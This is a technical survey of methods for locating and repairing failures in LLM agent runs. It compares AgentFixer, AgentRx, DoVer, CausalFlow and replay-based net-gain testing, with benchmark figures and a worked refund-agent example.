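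All three explanations have some support, but they apply to different failures. When an agent makes an irreversible mistake, there is usually a definite step to find, and better methods should find it more often. When several errors contribute or the agent just stops, it is a mistake to look for one exact step. A short list of candidate steps works better in both situations. Duan and colleagues' method ranked the labeled step first in 37.5% of the Who&When traces and in the top three in 77.8%, compared with 34.6% for three random guesses. An engineer can inspect those three steps, along with the prompts and tool definitions behind them.

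## How AgentFixer and AgentRx combine rules with judges

Some diagnostic systems use both rules and judges, because rules give exact evidence but only about narrow conditions, while judges can interpret a request but make mistakes. AgentFixer, which IBM published in March 2026, applies a fixed set of tools to every model call, whether or not the run failed. AgentRx, from Microsoft, starts with a failed run, writes checks for that run and gives a judge the list of checks that the run failed.

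### AgentFixer's fifteen tools

AgentFixer has fifteen failure-detection tools, in six groups, that examine a model call's input, how its prompt is written and its output. Eleven or twelve of them are LLM judges, and the rest are rule-based. The count is uncertain because Mulian and colleagues report three rule-based tools in their introduction but mark four in their list. A rule-based tool can check Python syntax with a parser, but only an LLM judge can assess whether a prompt's worked examples cover enough situations.

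The table gives the nine tools whose findings Mulian and colleagues list for CUGA. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Tool | What it reports | Example from the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| `LLMInputValidator` | Input that breaks the schema, the format or the prompt's instructions | The order list has no dates, although the prompt promises them. |
| `LLMOutputValidator` | Output that breaks the schema, the format or the prompt's instructions | The final message leaves out the amount. |
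| `InformationConsistencyChecker` | Inconsistent information | The tool returned $38, but the reply mentions $83. |
| `EdgeCaseInstructionChecker` | Missing instructions for unusual cases | The prompt doesn't cover orders with an earlier refund. |
| `FewShotCoverageChecker` | Gaps in the worked examples | No example has a customer with two orders. |
| `PromptConsistencyChecker` | Contradictions within the prompt | The policy requires confirmation, but an example skips it. |
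| `ReasoningActionMismatchDetector` | Actions that don't fit the reasoning | The agent decides on the kettle but calls the tool with the lamp's order number. |
| `TokenAnomalyDetector` | Unusual tokens or excessive repetition | One sentence appears 30 times. |
| `PythonCodeSyntaxChecker` | Syntax errors in Python code | A bracket is missing. |

AgentFixer assigns a severity level to each type of issue. Syntax errors and schema violations are critical. Format violations, inconsistent information and mismatches between reasoning and action are moderate. Departures from instructions, coverage gaps and odd tokens are minor. Because the level depends on the type of issue, ignoring an instruction to ask for confirmation could be rated minor even if the customer loses money.

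The mismatch detector would miss the wrong refund, and so would AgentScope's similar test. The tool that checks worked examples could flag the prompt before anyone loses money if no example shows a customer with several orders. But the same flag would appear in every run where the agent picks the right order, because the prompt is the same.

### CUGA on 24 AppWorld tasks

Mulian and colleagues ran CUGA on 24 AppWorld tasks with GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Medium, and recorded 1,940 model calls, each made by one of CUGA's eight agents. The tools examined the system prompt, input and output of each call, except for the syntax checker, which ran only on outputs that contained Python. The researchers excluded one erratic Mistral run with many empty inputs and outputs, which left 336 Mistral calls. This kept the run from distorting the averages, but it also removed a failure that a simple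 rule could have caught.

The API Planner agent had many issues in most categories. Its prompt requires a summary of the key observations from the input, and in some calls the summary was missing. An engineer would check the software that assembles the planner's input before blaming the planner's reasoning.

The worked examples often had gaps for API Planner and another planning agent, Plan Controller, but rarely for the other agents. In one case, the judge flagged Plan Controller for having no example of a task with some parts in progress and others not yet started, or of a planner that has to return to an earlier page. Instructions for edge cases were often missing for all the agents. For instance, the judge flagged an agent called Shortlister for lacking instructions on empty inputs, invalid data and ambiguous situations.

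These findings suggest that CUGA's planning prompts deserve attention first. However, planning prompts may contain more requirements than the others, which would give the tools more to flag even if the planners worked well. Python syntax errors are easier to interpret because a parser can confirm them. GPT-4o made far fewer of these errors than the other two models.

### What AgentFixer's flags mean

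AgentFixer's detection rates of 64–88% are hard to interpret because Mulian and colleagues don't compare the flags with human labels. They report neither precision (the share of flags that are correct) nor recall (the share of real defects that the tools flag). A rate of 88% could mean that CUGA has many small defects or that the tools raise many false alarms.

Running many tools makes false alarms more likely. Suppose each tool wrongly flags a share *f* of faultless calls, and the tools make their mistakes independently. The chance that at least one of *n* tools flags a faultless call is

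1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If fifteen tools each have a false-alarm rate of 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. Lowering that chance to 5% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.34% per tool. Runs in the CUGA study averaged about 27 calls, and even with a false-alarm rate of 5% per call, three quarters of faultless runs of that length would contain at least one flag.

Real tools don't err independently. For example, two judges that read the same confusing prompt may both misread it. The combined rate would be only 5% if all fifteen tools erred on the same calls, and 75% if no two ever erred on the same call. The 54% is therefore an illustration, not an estimate for AgentFixer, whose false-alarm rates are unknown.

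Even a correct flag may not help to identify failed runs. By Bayes' rule,

odds of failure after a flag = odds before × (share of failed runs flagged / share of successful runs flagged)

With GPT-4o, CUGA failed 10 of the 24 tasks, or 42%. Suppose a tool flags 80% of the failed runs and 80% of the successful ones. The fraction in parentheses is then 1, and a flagged run has a 42% chance of being a failure, the same as any other run. Flags on an agent's fixed prompt are especially likely to be uninformative in this way, since failed and successful runs share the same prompt.

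Mohammadi measures this in the refund-desk experiments with a score called paired discrimination, which is the share of faulty runs a judge flags minus the share it flags of the correct runs they were made from. The Llama judge that flagged nearly every run scored about zero, and the Qwen judge that checked every step scored 0.83. Naagarajan and Streif similarly found that a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model labeled 99% of their τ-bench runs as failures, and its stated probabilities ranked the runs no better than chance.

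Mulian and colleagues could make a similar comparison with their existing data by reporting how often each tool flagged runs that passed AppWorld's tests and runs that failed them. They would have to compare runs of the same task where possible, because harder tasks may produce both more flags and more failures.

AgentFixer defends the high rates as the result of deliberate sensitivity: its tools look for any departure from a stated requirement, so that engineers can correct problems before they cause a failure. The paper also argues that small deviations burden later components even when a model can cope with them. This aim is reasonable. A contradiction in a prompt is worth removing even if GPT-4o follows the correct instruction, because a smaller model might follow the wrong one.

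The number of flagged calls is a poor measure for that purpose, though, because one gap in API Planner's prompt could produce a flag in every call that uses the prompt, and an engineer would need to fix the gap only once. Precision still matters, because an engineer who acts on a false flag adds unnecessary text to the prompt and may create a new problem. Mulian and colleagues later revised CUGA's prompts and tested the result on WebArena, but they tested groups of changes, so we can't tell from the scores which flags were correct.

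### Studies that measured false alarms

Two other studies measured what AgentFixer's evaluation left out. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) tested rules and judges on agents that work with simulated hospital records. She made 416 faulty runs by copying 193 correct runs and inserting one clinical error into each copy. A rule-based checker caught 71% of the faults, a majority vote of six judges caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%.

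The combination worked well because the rules and the judges missed different faults:

| Inserted fault | Rule-based checker | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped a required laboratory check | 100% | 95% |
| Ordered the wrong test, drug or referral | 0% | 100% |
| Changed the unit of a dose or value | 30% | 100% |
| Reported a value that contradicts the record | 70% | 35% |

The judges sometimes accepted wrong values even when they had detected the contradiction. In nine of the 40 mistaken "safe" verdicts that Ghafouri reviewed, the judge's explanation acknowledged it. A rule that compares the two numbers would flag every mismatch it finds, regardless of how a judge would rate its importance.

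The 97% is weaker evidence about false alarms, because Ghafouri included a correct run only if it had passed the rule-based checker, so the checker couldn't raise a false alarm on those runs. Some separate evidence suggests that it rarely does. The checker flagged nine of 587 unaltered runs that passed the benchmark's own tests, and in all nine the agent had skipped a laboratory result it needed. But the judges' false alarms would matter in a hospital. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of runs contained a fault, only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct. If 5% did, 63% would be.

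A few precise rules can avoid much of this problem. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) used a program that recalculated the total in an agent's answer from its tool results. It caught 60% of failures. Adding a rule that checked whether the agent had made every required call raised this to 96%. The program flagged none of 63 successful runs. A statistical monitor trained on normal runs caught 54% of the failures and wrongly flagged 17% of the successful runs.

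Dubey then applied the same rules to 120 new runs. The rules caught 93% of the failures and again raised no false alarms, in 64 successful runs. They need a total to recalculate and a known list of required calls, so these rates wouldn't carry over to an open-ended request. The samples of successful runs are also small. With no false alarms in 63 runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 5.7%.

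### AgentFixer's root-cause tools

AgentFixer uses two tools, LLM-RC and T-RC, to look for the cause of the issues it detects. For each log, they return the root cause, if they find one, along with the agents it affected, its severity and a recommended repair. T-RC can also use the findings of the detection tools.

Mulian and colleagues give an example of each. In one run, CUGA had to add up the prices in an Amazon cart, and LLM-RC reported that two agents had failed because they lacked the necessary tools. The researchers confirmed the failure by searching the log. LLM-RC had saved them considerable time, because the log was 200 MB. But its explanation closely follows the reason the agents themselves gave. AppWorld does have an Amazon app with functions for agents to call, so an engineer would still have to find out why these agents couldn't use them.

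T-RC blamed the misnamed field `applications`, which the input validator had already flagged.

Mulian and colleagues also tried comparing a failed run with a successful run of the same task. On 13 of the 24 tasks, at least one of the three models succeeded and at least one failed. Each of these tasks gives two such pairs of runs, whether one model succeeded or two, for a total of 26.

For each pair, GPT-4o diagnosed the failure twice. The single-trace tool used only the findings from the failed run, while the comparison tool used both runs and also listed their main differences. The researchers preferred the comparison tool's diagnosis in 12 pairs and rated the two as similar in the other 14.

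In one task, the user asked how many days remained on a Spotify subscription, rounded to the nearest number. The single-trace tool reported that the last agent had not produced a valid final answer, which describes the failure without explaining it. The comparison tool found that the failed run's code had rounded the number incorrectly, which a developer could act on.

A result of 12 to 0 is unlikely to be chance, even though pairs from the same task are related. But the people who built the tools also decided which diagnosis was better, without independent labels for the true cause, and they call the experiment small. The method is also only useful for tasks that have a successful run. The shop could rerun the refund request with another model, but someone would have to know that the second run was correct before using it as a reference.

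Two runs can also differ in ways that didn't cause the failure. A successful refund run would differ from the failed one at step 3, where the agent chooses the order, but it might also call the tools in another sequence or word the reply differently. The model that compares the runs has to identify which difference caused the failure.

### How AgentRx works

AgentRx makes more use of rules, but a language model writes them. It takes a failed run, the tool schemas and, if there is one, the policy the agent had to follow, and processes them in five stages.

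First, an adapter converts the log into a common trace format, in which each step has a number, a role and its content. This lets the rest of the system work on logs from different agents. Barke and colleagues ran it on the MAST traces without changing its code.

A language model then writes constraints, which are conditions that a correct run should satisfy. Global constraints come from the tool schemas and the policy and apply to the whole run. For example, the agent must get the customer's consent before it changes an order. Dynamic constraints depend on the task and on what has happened so far, such as the values a tool has returned. The model can write them all at once from the full trace, or step by step, using only the trace up to each step.

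Each constraint has a guard and an assertion. The guard determines when the constraint applies, for example only when the agent calls a certain tool. The assertion is the condition to test. Here is how a dynamic constraint for the refund run might look, in simplified form:

```
name:       refund_matches_second_order
guard:      the agent calls refund_order, and the customer
            asked for "the second one"
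assertion:  order_id is the later of the two orders by date
```

At step 6, the guard is true and the assertion is false, because the lamp order is the earlier one. The guard prevents the constraint from flagging runs where the customer named the product instead. AgentRx can write such a specific rule because it reads the request first. But if its model misread the phrase the way the agent did, it would write a rule that the lamp refund passes.

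Next, AgentRx tests the constraints. Some assertions are short Python programs. In one τ-bench run, a customer asked how many T-shirt options were available, and the generated program counted the available ones in the tool's result and compared the count with the agent's answer. Other assertions, such as that the customer clearly agreed to a change, need a language model, which rates each criterion as a clear pass, a clear failure or unclear. AgentRx records a violation only if at least one criterion clearly failed.

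AgentRx logs each violation with its step number, the constraint and the evidence. A judge then reads the whole trace and the log, and returns the critical step and one of AgentRx's nine failure categories. The judge's prompt includes a warning that some violations may be false or irrelevant. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) says the log "informs rather than dictates the judgment".

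### What the violation log adds

Barke and colleagues tested whether the log helps by having GPT-5 judge the same traces with and without it. They ran each version three times on their 170 labeled runs. The table shows how often GPT-5 named the exact critical step.

| Runs | Judge alone | With log, constraints written step by step | With log, constraints written in one go |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (39) | 29.9% | 42.7% | 41.0% |
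| Flash (42) | 80.2% | 81.7% | 81.0% |
| Magentic-One (44) | 32.6% | 34.1% | 34.8% |
| RelWork (45) | 51.9% | 61.5% | 47.4% |

On τ-bench, the log helped the judge find the right step in about five more of the 39 runs. The agents in these runs follow a written policy and use well-defined tools, so precise constraints are easier to write. On Magentic-One, the gain was less than one run. Its agents search the open web and handle files, so there are fewer firm rules to check, and their traces are the longest in the benchmark. Step-by-step constraints raise accuracy over all four sets, weighted by the number of runs, from about 49% to 55%.

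Barke and colleagues also tried a checklist of yes/no questions about each failure category. On Magentic-One, the checklist and the violation log together reached 35.6%. The judge's wrong answers were also closer to the labeled step, at an average of 12.4 steps away instead of 22.5. On Flash, the checklist without the log gave the best result, 82.5%.

The paper's headline figure is much larger, a 75% average relative improvement over an adapted version of the Who&When method. On τ-bench, that method found 18.8% of the critical steps, while AgentRx's judge found 29.9% without the violation log and 42.7% with it. On RelWork, the figures were 32.6%, 51.9% and 61.5%. The judge achieved nearly half of the gain on τ-bench and two thirds of the gain on RelWork without the log, so the comparison with the judge alone is a better measure of what the constraints contribute.

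Microsoft's announcement, *Systematic debugging for AI agents*, describes an earlier release with 115 runs and reports gains of 23.6 percentage points in finding the step and 22.9 points in identifying the cause. The figures here come from the later version of the paper, which has 170 runs.

The log's value also varies with the model. When o3 replaced GPT-5 as the judge, the log alone raised step accuracy by 4 points on Flash and 2 on RelWork but lowered it by about 2 on τ-bench and 1 on Magentic-One. When o3 also had the checklist, the log raised its accuracy on τ-bench from 29.9% to 34.2%. With DeepSeek-V3.2 both writing the constraints and judging the runs, the log improved its accuracy at naming the failure category by 6 to 9 points on Flash and τ-bench. On the other two sets, its results changed by 3 points or less in either direction.

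The log helped with some kinds of failure much more than others. On τ-bench, the judge with the checklist recognized plans that misread the user's request in 5.6% of attempts without the log and 61.1% with it. But with or without the log, it never identified a failure caused by missing details from the user, although these make up a third of the τ-bench runs. In one of them, the simulated customer's instructions mentioned a black lamp without specifying which of several. The annotators knew that the agent's choice didn't match the answer key. A judge that reads only the conversation may have no way to tell, which would explain why it never identified these failures, but Barke and colleagues didn't test this.

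The judge alone cost $0.05 per run. AgentRx cost $0.18 with constraints written in one go, and about 81% of that was for writing them. The best results in the table used step-by-step constraints, which cost more because they need more model calls. With constraints written in one go, accuracy averaged about 51% over the four sets, only 2 percentage points above the judge alone. Nearly all the improvement was on τ-bench. These constraints appear to have lowered accuracy on RelWork, though results there varied considerably between repeated runs. A team could reasonably pay for constraints on agents with strict policies and use a plain judge for the rest.

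### When violations mislead the judge

A model writes the constraints, so they can be wrong. The program that checked the T-shirt count takes the number directly before the word "available", or the first number in the message if no number precedes that word. If the agent had written "For order 2, we have 10 options", the program would have compared the 2 with the true count and recorded a false violation. AgentRx has an optional stage in which a model removes constraints likely to cause false alarms.

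A log can also direct attention to the wrong kind of failure. In one Flash run, a database query failed because the agent couldn't reach the server, which is a system failure. But most of the violations in the log concerned whether the agent had used an approved query and the right group of servers, which suggested a badly formed request.

Other violations are real but happen too late in the run to have caused the failure. For example, AgentRx wrongly blamed the safety block in the Magentic-One run where the PDF never downloaded.

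The large number of violations makes such mistakes more likely. With DeepSeek-V3.2, AgentRx recorded 356 violations on τ-bench, about nine per run, but each run has only one critical step. The judge has to decide which violation matters, if any does. The benchmark contains only failed runs, so it doesn't show how many violations a successful run would produce. AgentRx's violations therefore have the same limitation as AgentFixer's flags if a team uses them to detect failures.

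In the one outside test of AgentRx, *Beyond Corrected Memory* (2026) adapted it to decide whether agents had broken particular agreements in 360 runs. On one of the paper's three benchmarks, AgentRx had an average F1 score of 0.59 across the possible answers, compared with 0.63 for a set of strong rules and 0.75 for the paper's own method. This result is a reason not to assume that generated constraints beat handwritten ones. It doesn't show how well AgentRx finds critical steps, because AgentRx was built for a different task and its diagnosis of the whole run had to be translated into answers about single agreements.

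### Fixed tools and generated constraints

The two systems suit different stages of an engineer's work.

| | AgentFixer | AgentRx |
|---|---|---|
| Runs it examines | Successful and failed | Failed only |
| Source of its checks | Fifteen prebuilt tools, mostly judges | Constraints that a model writes for each run |
| What it returns | Issues with severity levels, possible causes and recommended repairs | One critical step, one failure category and the violations |
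| Comparison with human labels | None | 170 failed runs |

AgentFixer can find a contradictory prompt before it causes a failure, and it recommends what to change. AgentRx can't do this because it needs a failed run to analyze. It is better suited to investigating a specific complaint, such as a customer's report of a wrong refund, because its constraints can refer to that customer's words and orders. Strands Agents' *Detectors*, part of Amazon's toolkit for building agents, instead starts with a language model that lists the failures in a trace, with evidence and confidence ratings. Another analysis then separates causes from consequences and recommends repairs.

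The evidence for AgentRx is stronger because Barke and colleagues compared it with human labels and measured the log's contribution separately. But agreement with a label shows only that the judge chose the same step as the annotators. According to *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, the next task is to test whether a repair guided by the suggested location restores the expected behavior. AgentFixer's diagnoses need the same test. For example, an engineer who suspects the field name `applications` can correct it, rerun the task and see whether the agent succeeds.

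## Testing a suspected cause by changing it and rerunning

An engineer who blames step 3 of the refund run believes the customer would have received $54 if the agent had picked A-1077 there. The trace can't confirm this, because it records only the run in which the agent picked the lamp. To test it, the engineer restores the run to just before step 3, replaces the agent's conclusion with A-1077 and lets the same agent continue. Researchers call such a change an intervention. It corrects only that run, whereas a lasting change to a prompt or tool also has to work on other requests.

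Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, show why reading a trace is not enough to find the cause of a failure. They re-examined 29 of the hand-built team's traces in Who&When and found the label doubtful in 14. In nine of those, the agents had tried several plans in turn, and each attempt could contain its own decisive mistake. GPT-5 named the labeled step in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the doubtful ones. A rerun avoids the dispute over labels because it tests whether the task succeeds after the change. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) also argues that tracing a failure to its cause requires a rerun.

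### What has to be restored

To resume at step 3, the harness needs the exact messages the model had received and the shop's database as it was then. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records every model response and tool result along with the request that produced it. To replay a run, the system restarts the agents from the original task and initial state. It checks each request they make against the record, returns the recorded result if they match, and stops the replay if they don't. At the chosen step, the system applies the change and switches to live models and tools.

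Ordinary logs rarely contain enough information to change a suspected cause and rerun the task. Ma and colleagues couldn't use the published logs from Who&When and MAST, so they ran the tasks again and saved a checkpoint at each step. They report that adding checkpoints to two agent frameworks took considerable engineering work.

Live side effects are a harder problem. Restoring the shop's database wouldn't bring back the $38 that went to the customer's card or recall a confirmation email, and a rerun could pay out again. Outside services also change between runs. In one case from Luan and colleagues, Wikipedia responded normally in the original run but returned an error for too many requests in the replay. The shop therefore needs a test copy of its database and a simulated payment service. A result from this setup may not hold in production if, for example, the real payment service sometimes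 times out and the simulated one never does.

Canale and Soulis (2026) avoid these problems in *ReplayRCA* by using a simulated back office for an online retailer. Before they change anything, their software repeats every recorded action and checks that each result is byte-for-byte identical to the original.

Even a perfect restoration doesn't determine what happens next, because the model's output is partly random. Luan and colleagues restored one failed run to the same point three times, and the agents gave three different unsupported answers. Over 536 failed runs, restoring the history up to the labeled step reproduced the failure 81% of the time, compared with 68% for rerunning from the start. One successful rerun is therefore weak evidence that a repair worked.

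### The net gain of a repair

A fair test compares the replacement with the original action. Let *h* be the history before a step, *a* the agent's original action and *a*′ the replacement. The executor, *e*, is whatever carries out the rest of the run: a model with its prompt, sampling settings and rules for handling invalid actions. Let *p*ₑ(*h*, *a*) be the probability that the run succeeds if *a* follows *h* and *e* does the rest. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, define

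net gain = *p*ₑ(*h*, *a*′) − *p*ₑ(*h*, *a*)

Both terms must use the same executor. If the refund agent succeeds in 90% of reruns after the engineer corrects step 3, and in 40% when its original conclusion is left in place, the net gain is 0.5. The agent can succeed without the correction because it sometimes notices the mistake later.

Without the second term, a useless repair can look effective. Suppose a replacement does nothing, so the agent still has a 0.4 chance of success, and the engineer accepts a repair if at least two of three reruns succeed. The chance of acceptance is

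3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.288 + 0.064 = 0.352

The useless repair passes 35% of the time. If the engineer tries useless repairs at three different steps, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.648³, or 73%. A real repair that raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.7 passes 78% of the time.

Rerunning the original action as well removes this bias, but the estimate is still rough with only a few reruns. In the last example, the true net gain is 0.3. With *n* reruns of each action, the standard error of the estimated gain is √((0.4 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3) / *n*), which is 0.39 for three reruns and 0.12 for thirty.

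Canale and Soulis ran each replacement five times and the original action five times. They used 62 failed runs from small agents, chosen because the agents rarely recovered when restarted before their first irreversible action. Yet when they restarted these runs at random steps without changing anything, 27.7% of the reruns succeeded.

In one task, an agent paid a customer compensation for late deliveries but sent an incomplete email. Seven of 13 diagnosing models rewrote the email, and all five reruns of each repair succeeded, compared with one in five for the original email, a net gain of 0.8. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of a refund one step earlier. None of its five reruns succeeded, compared with three of five for the original refund, a net gain of −0.6.

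Successful runs can also fail by chance when repeated. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed. Their comparison of repair methods gives some idea of how much it helps to target a particular step. Up to three complete reruns rescued 6.9% of the 536 failures. A single intervention at a step that rules and a judge had marked as suspicious rescued 20.1%, while one at a random step, without the judge's guidance, rescued 3.7%.

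A rerun may succeed even though the original fault remains. In one task, agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. They never found the weather records, but in one rerun they guessed 30% from general knowledge, and the benchmark scored the answer as correct.

### DoVer, Causal Agent Replay and CausalFlow

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) and *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) also test suspected steps by changing them and rerunning, but their rules for accepting a result differ from DoVer's.

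| System | What it changes | When it accepts a result | How it was tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoVer | An instruction or plan | At least two of three reruns succeed | Reruns of real agents |
| Causal Agent Replay | Nothing; the same model chooses the step again | The step is the latest one with a clear effect on the failure rate | Artificial models with known causes |
| CausalFlow | One step, corrected by a language model | At least one of three corrections leads to success | Real execution for code, predicted outcomes for web browsing |

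DoVer (ICLR 2026) divides a failed run into attempts, each beginning with a new plan. For each attempt, GPT-4o identifies a suspected step and edits either the plan or the coordinating agent's instruction to another agent. With the Magentic-One agents, 17.6% of reruns with these edits succeeded on the Who&When tasks and 27.5% on the easiest level of GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant questions. With another set of agents, 49.0% succeeded on math problems. These figures include any reruns that would have succeeded without the edit.

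Besides "validated", DoVer has three verdicts for a hypothesis. A hypothesis is "partially validated" if the agents carried out the edit and made progress but still failed, and "refuted" if they carried it out but made too little progress. The remaining cases are "inconclusive", often because the agents didn't follow the edited instruction. Inconclusive cases made up 58% to 67% of the attempts on the Who&When tasks and 29% on the easier GAIA tasks.

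One inconclusive test revealed a missing tool. DoVer told the web-browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no way to do that and scrolled down one page instead. After Ma and colleagues added a scrolling tool and improved PDF handling, DoVer could solve three of the inconclusive cases. A "refuted" verdict rules out only the edit that was tried, and a better edit at the same step might have worked.

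Causal Agent Replay tests a step without needing a corrected action. It keeps the earlier steps fixed, has the same model choose again at that step, and runs the agent to the end many times. If the failure rate drops clearly, the original choice may have mattered. But choosing again at step 1 of the refund run also leads to a new choice at step 3, so the harmless plan at step 1 would seem to have an effect. Shah therefore selects the latest step where the confidence interval for the effect excludes zero. If new choices at steps 4 to 8 almost never prevent the refund failure, the method selects step 3.

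For failures that need two errors, Shah divides the blame using Shapley values, which average a step's effect over every combination of the other steps. In one test model, the run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when resampled. If both are resampled, the failure rate is 0.3² = 0.09. Keeping the first error and resampling only the second step raises the rate by 0.21, to 0.3. If the second error is already kept, keeping the first as well raises the rate by 0.7, from 0.3 to 1. The first step's share of the blame is the average of these two increases, 0.455, and the second step's share is the same by symmetry. The software estimated 0.44 and 0.45, and about zero for an irrelevant third step. This confirms the calculation, but tests on artificial models don't measure how well the method works on real agents. The method also doesn't cover real tools with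 side effects.

CausalFlow has a language model propose three small corrections for each step, and marks the step as responsible if any of them leads to success. If an agent's reruns succeed 40% of the time without any correction, a step would be marked as responsible 78% of the time even if all three corrections were useless. Bonagiri and colleagues report repairs for 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%) across math, programming, question answering and medical browsing.

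For the two browsing benchmarks, CausalFlow used a language model to predict the outcome of each correction instead of running the agent again. Manual checks of 30 repairs from each benchmark supported 91% of them on one and 86% on the other. The prompts for writing repairs also included the correct answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Removing the answer lowered performance by 21 percentage points on the question-answering benchmark and 6 on medical browsing. A shop investigating a customer complaint would not have the correct answer to include. On programming tasks, where tests could check the result, asking a model to revise its program repaired 80.3% of failures, compared with CausalFlow's 41.2%, although CausalFlow made smaller edits.

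### Who should rerun the candidates

Reruns are expensive, so a team may want to use something other than the deployed agent to choose between repairs. Liao and Liang measured what is lost by doing so. They ran their main tests in two text environments. In ALFWorld, an agent does household tasks such as finding and moving objects. WebShop is a simulated store that scores each purchase from 0 to 1 by how well it fits the request. The agents under repair were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

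For each agent and environment, the experiment used 60 failed runs, selected without checking whether a repair would help. It tested an early, a middle and a late step in each run, with possible replacement actions drawn from language models, from a program with access to hidden information, and at random. ALFWorld had about six candidates per step and WebShop had ten or eleven. The deployed agent then ran each candidate and the original action ten times. Half of these reruns were used to choose a repair and the other half to measure its net gain, so the same lucky rerun couldn't both affect the choice and inflate the measured gain.

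The table shows how much net gain the deployed agent lost when something else chose the repair. When another model chose, it had five reruns per candidate, the same as the deployed agent.

| Who chose the repair | Agent under repair | Loss in ALFWorld (success probability) | Loss in WebShop (reward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.07 | 0.08 |
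| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Same agent, greedy replay | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Same agent, greedy replay | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Fine-tuned successors | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55–0.60 | Not tested |

The WebShop losses look small partly because there was less to gain. For the 7B agent, choosing with its own reruns instead of at random gained 0.71 in ALFWorld and 0.16 in WebShop. The 14B model therefore lost 36% of the available gain in ALFWorld and 45% in WebShop.

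One failed ALFWorld run shows how a stronger model can choose a bad repair for a weaker one. Going to the fridge was the best repair for both models, but at step 0 for the 7B agent and at step 20 for the 14B model. From step 0, the 14B model succeeded without help, so the repair gained it nothing there. This can't fully explain the loss, which was still 0.17 in the 41 of 60 runs where the 14B model succeeded less than half the time from the point where the 7B agent most needed help. New reruns of 37 cases in which the models had disagreed confirmed that, on average, each did better with its own choice.

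Extra reruns by the 14B model improved its choice of repairs slowly. With twenty reruns per candidate, it chose repairs with a net gain of 0.63, about the same as the 7B agent achieved with one rerun of its own per candidate. With five reruns per candidate, the 7B agent reached 0.82.

Greedy replay always picks the model's most probable next token, so it needs only one rerun per candidate and is easier to reproduce. But the deployed agents sampled their tokens, and a candidate that fails under greedy replay may often succeed with sampling. A greedy agent also tends to get stuck repeating a mistake.

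The fine-tuned successors were the worst evaluators in this comparison. Liao and Liang trained four successors from the 7B agent on repairs it had tested itself. Without any repair, the original agent succeeded 12% of the time from the chosen steps, and the successors 21–46%. The successors no longer needed a repair at 73–82% of the steps where the original did, and the choice between repairs made little difference to them even when it mattered greatly to the original. The successors lost only 0.02 to 0.05 when they used the original agent's choices, mainly because they had little left to gain. A team that updates its model should therefore check whether old repairs are still needed.

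Liao and Liang also tested a judge that read the log without rerunning anything. They used 30 ALFWorld failures in which earlier reruns had shown that some repair helped. The judge, Qwen3.8-flash with reasoning turned on, lost 0.53 compared with the agent's own reruns. The log didn't show what was inside closed containers. When given the containers' contents, the judge found the right kind of action every time but the best step in only 47% of the runs, and it still lost 0.19. In a small grid world where the agent could see everything, the judge lost only 0.06.

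On the agent's own reruns of the same 30 failures, DoVer's two-of-three acceptance rule lost 0.23, CausalFlow's single-success rule lost 0.28, and Causal Agent Replay's latest-step rule lost 0.19. The first two accept repairs without ranking them, so a lucky repair can count as much as a reliable one. The latest-step rule lost nothing in the grid world, where a trap can make a particular step decisive, but ALFWorld has no irreversible actions.

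The result on τ²-bench is inconclusive. The test used 115 failed conversations, with Qwen3.5-2B as the agent under repair. Choosing with the larger Qwen3.5-4B's reruns instead of the agent's own lost 0.03, but choosing with the agent's own reruns was only 0.10 better than choosing at random. The researchers had decided in advance that a test needed a clearly larger benefit to be informative. There was little to repair because the original action already led to success in half of the reruns.

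One remedy is to do the reruns with the deployed agent itself. In ALFWorld, five reruns per candidate meant 107 reruns for each failed run, and cutting the number per candidate to three lost only 0.02. In a method that needed fewer reruns, a language model named one step and proposed two alternatives, and the agent ran each alternative three times. The net gain was 0.32, compared with 0.22 for applying the first proposal untested. Always choosing the better of the two proposals would have gained only 0.37, so more reruns of the same proposals would have helped little.

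### Larger agents and longer repairs

The case for using the same executor applies to agents of any size, because the chance of finishing a task depends on which model finishes it. The size of the loss may differ for larger or smaller agents, since Liao and Liang repaired only agents with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Even among these, the loss varied widely with the pair of models and the environment.

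A stronger agent may also have fewer failures that a single change can fix. Canale and Soulis tried to collect repeated failures from Qwen 3.8 Flash, which passed 92% of their late-delivery tasks at the first attempt, and found only three in 210 attempts. When they replayed these without a repair, the agent succeeded 60% to 80% of the time, so even a perfect repair could have raised the success rate by only 20 to 40 percentage points. Two successes in three reruns would be almost no evidence that a repair worked for an agent like this.

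Large models can still propose useful repairs. Canale and Soulis gave 13 frontier models the full traces of the 62 failures by smaller agents, then reran the original agents with the models' repairs. The repairs had average net gains of 0.32 to 0.51. The ALFWorld judge did poorly, but it had to guess what was in a closed container, whereas these models could correct an agent by making it read a document or order it had skipped. Neither study tested repairs to a frontier model's own failures.

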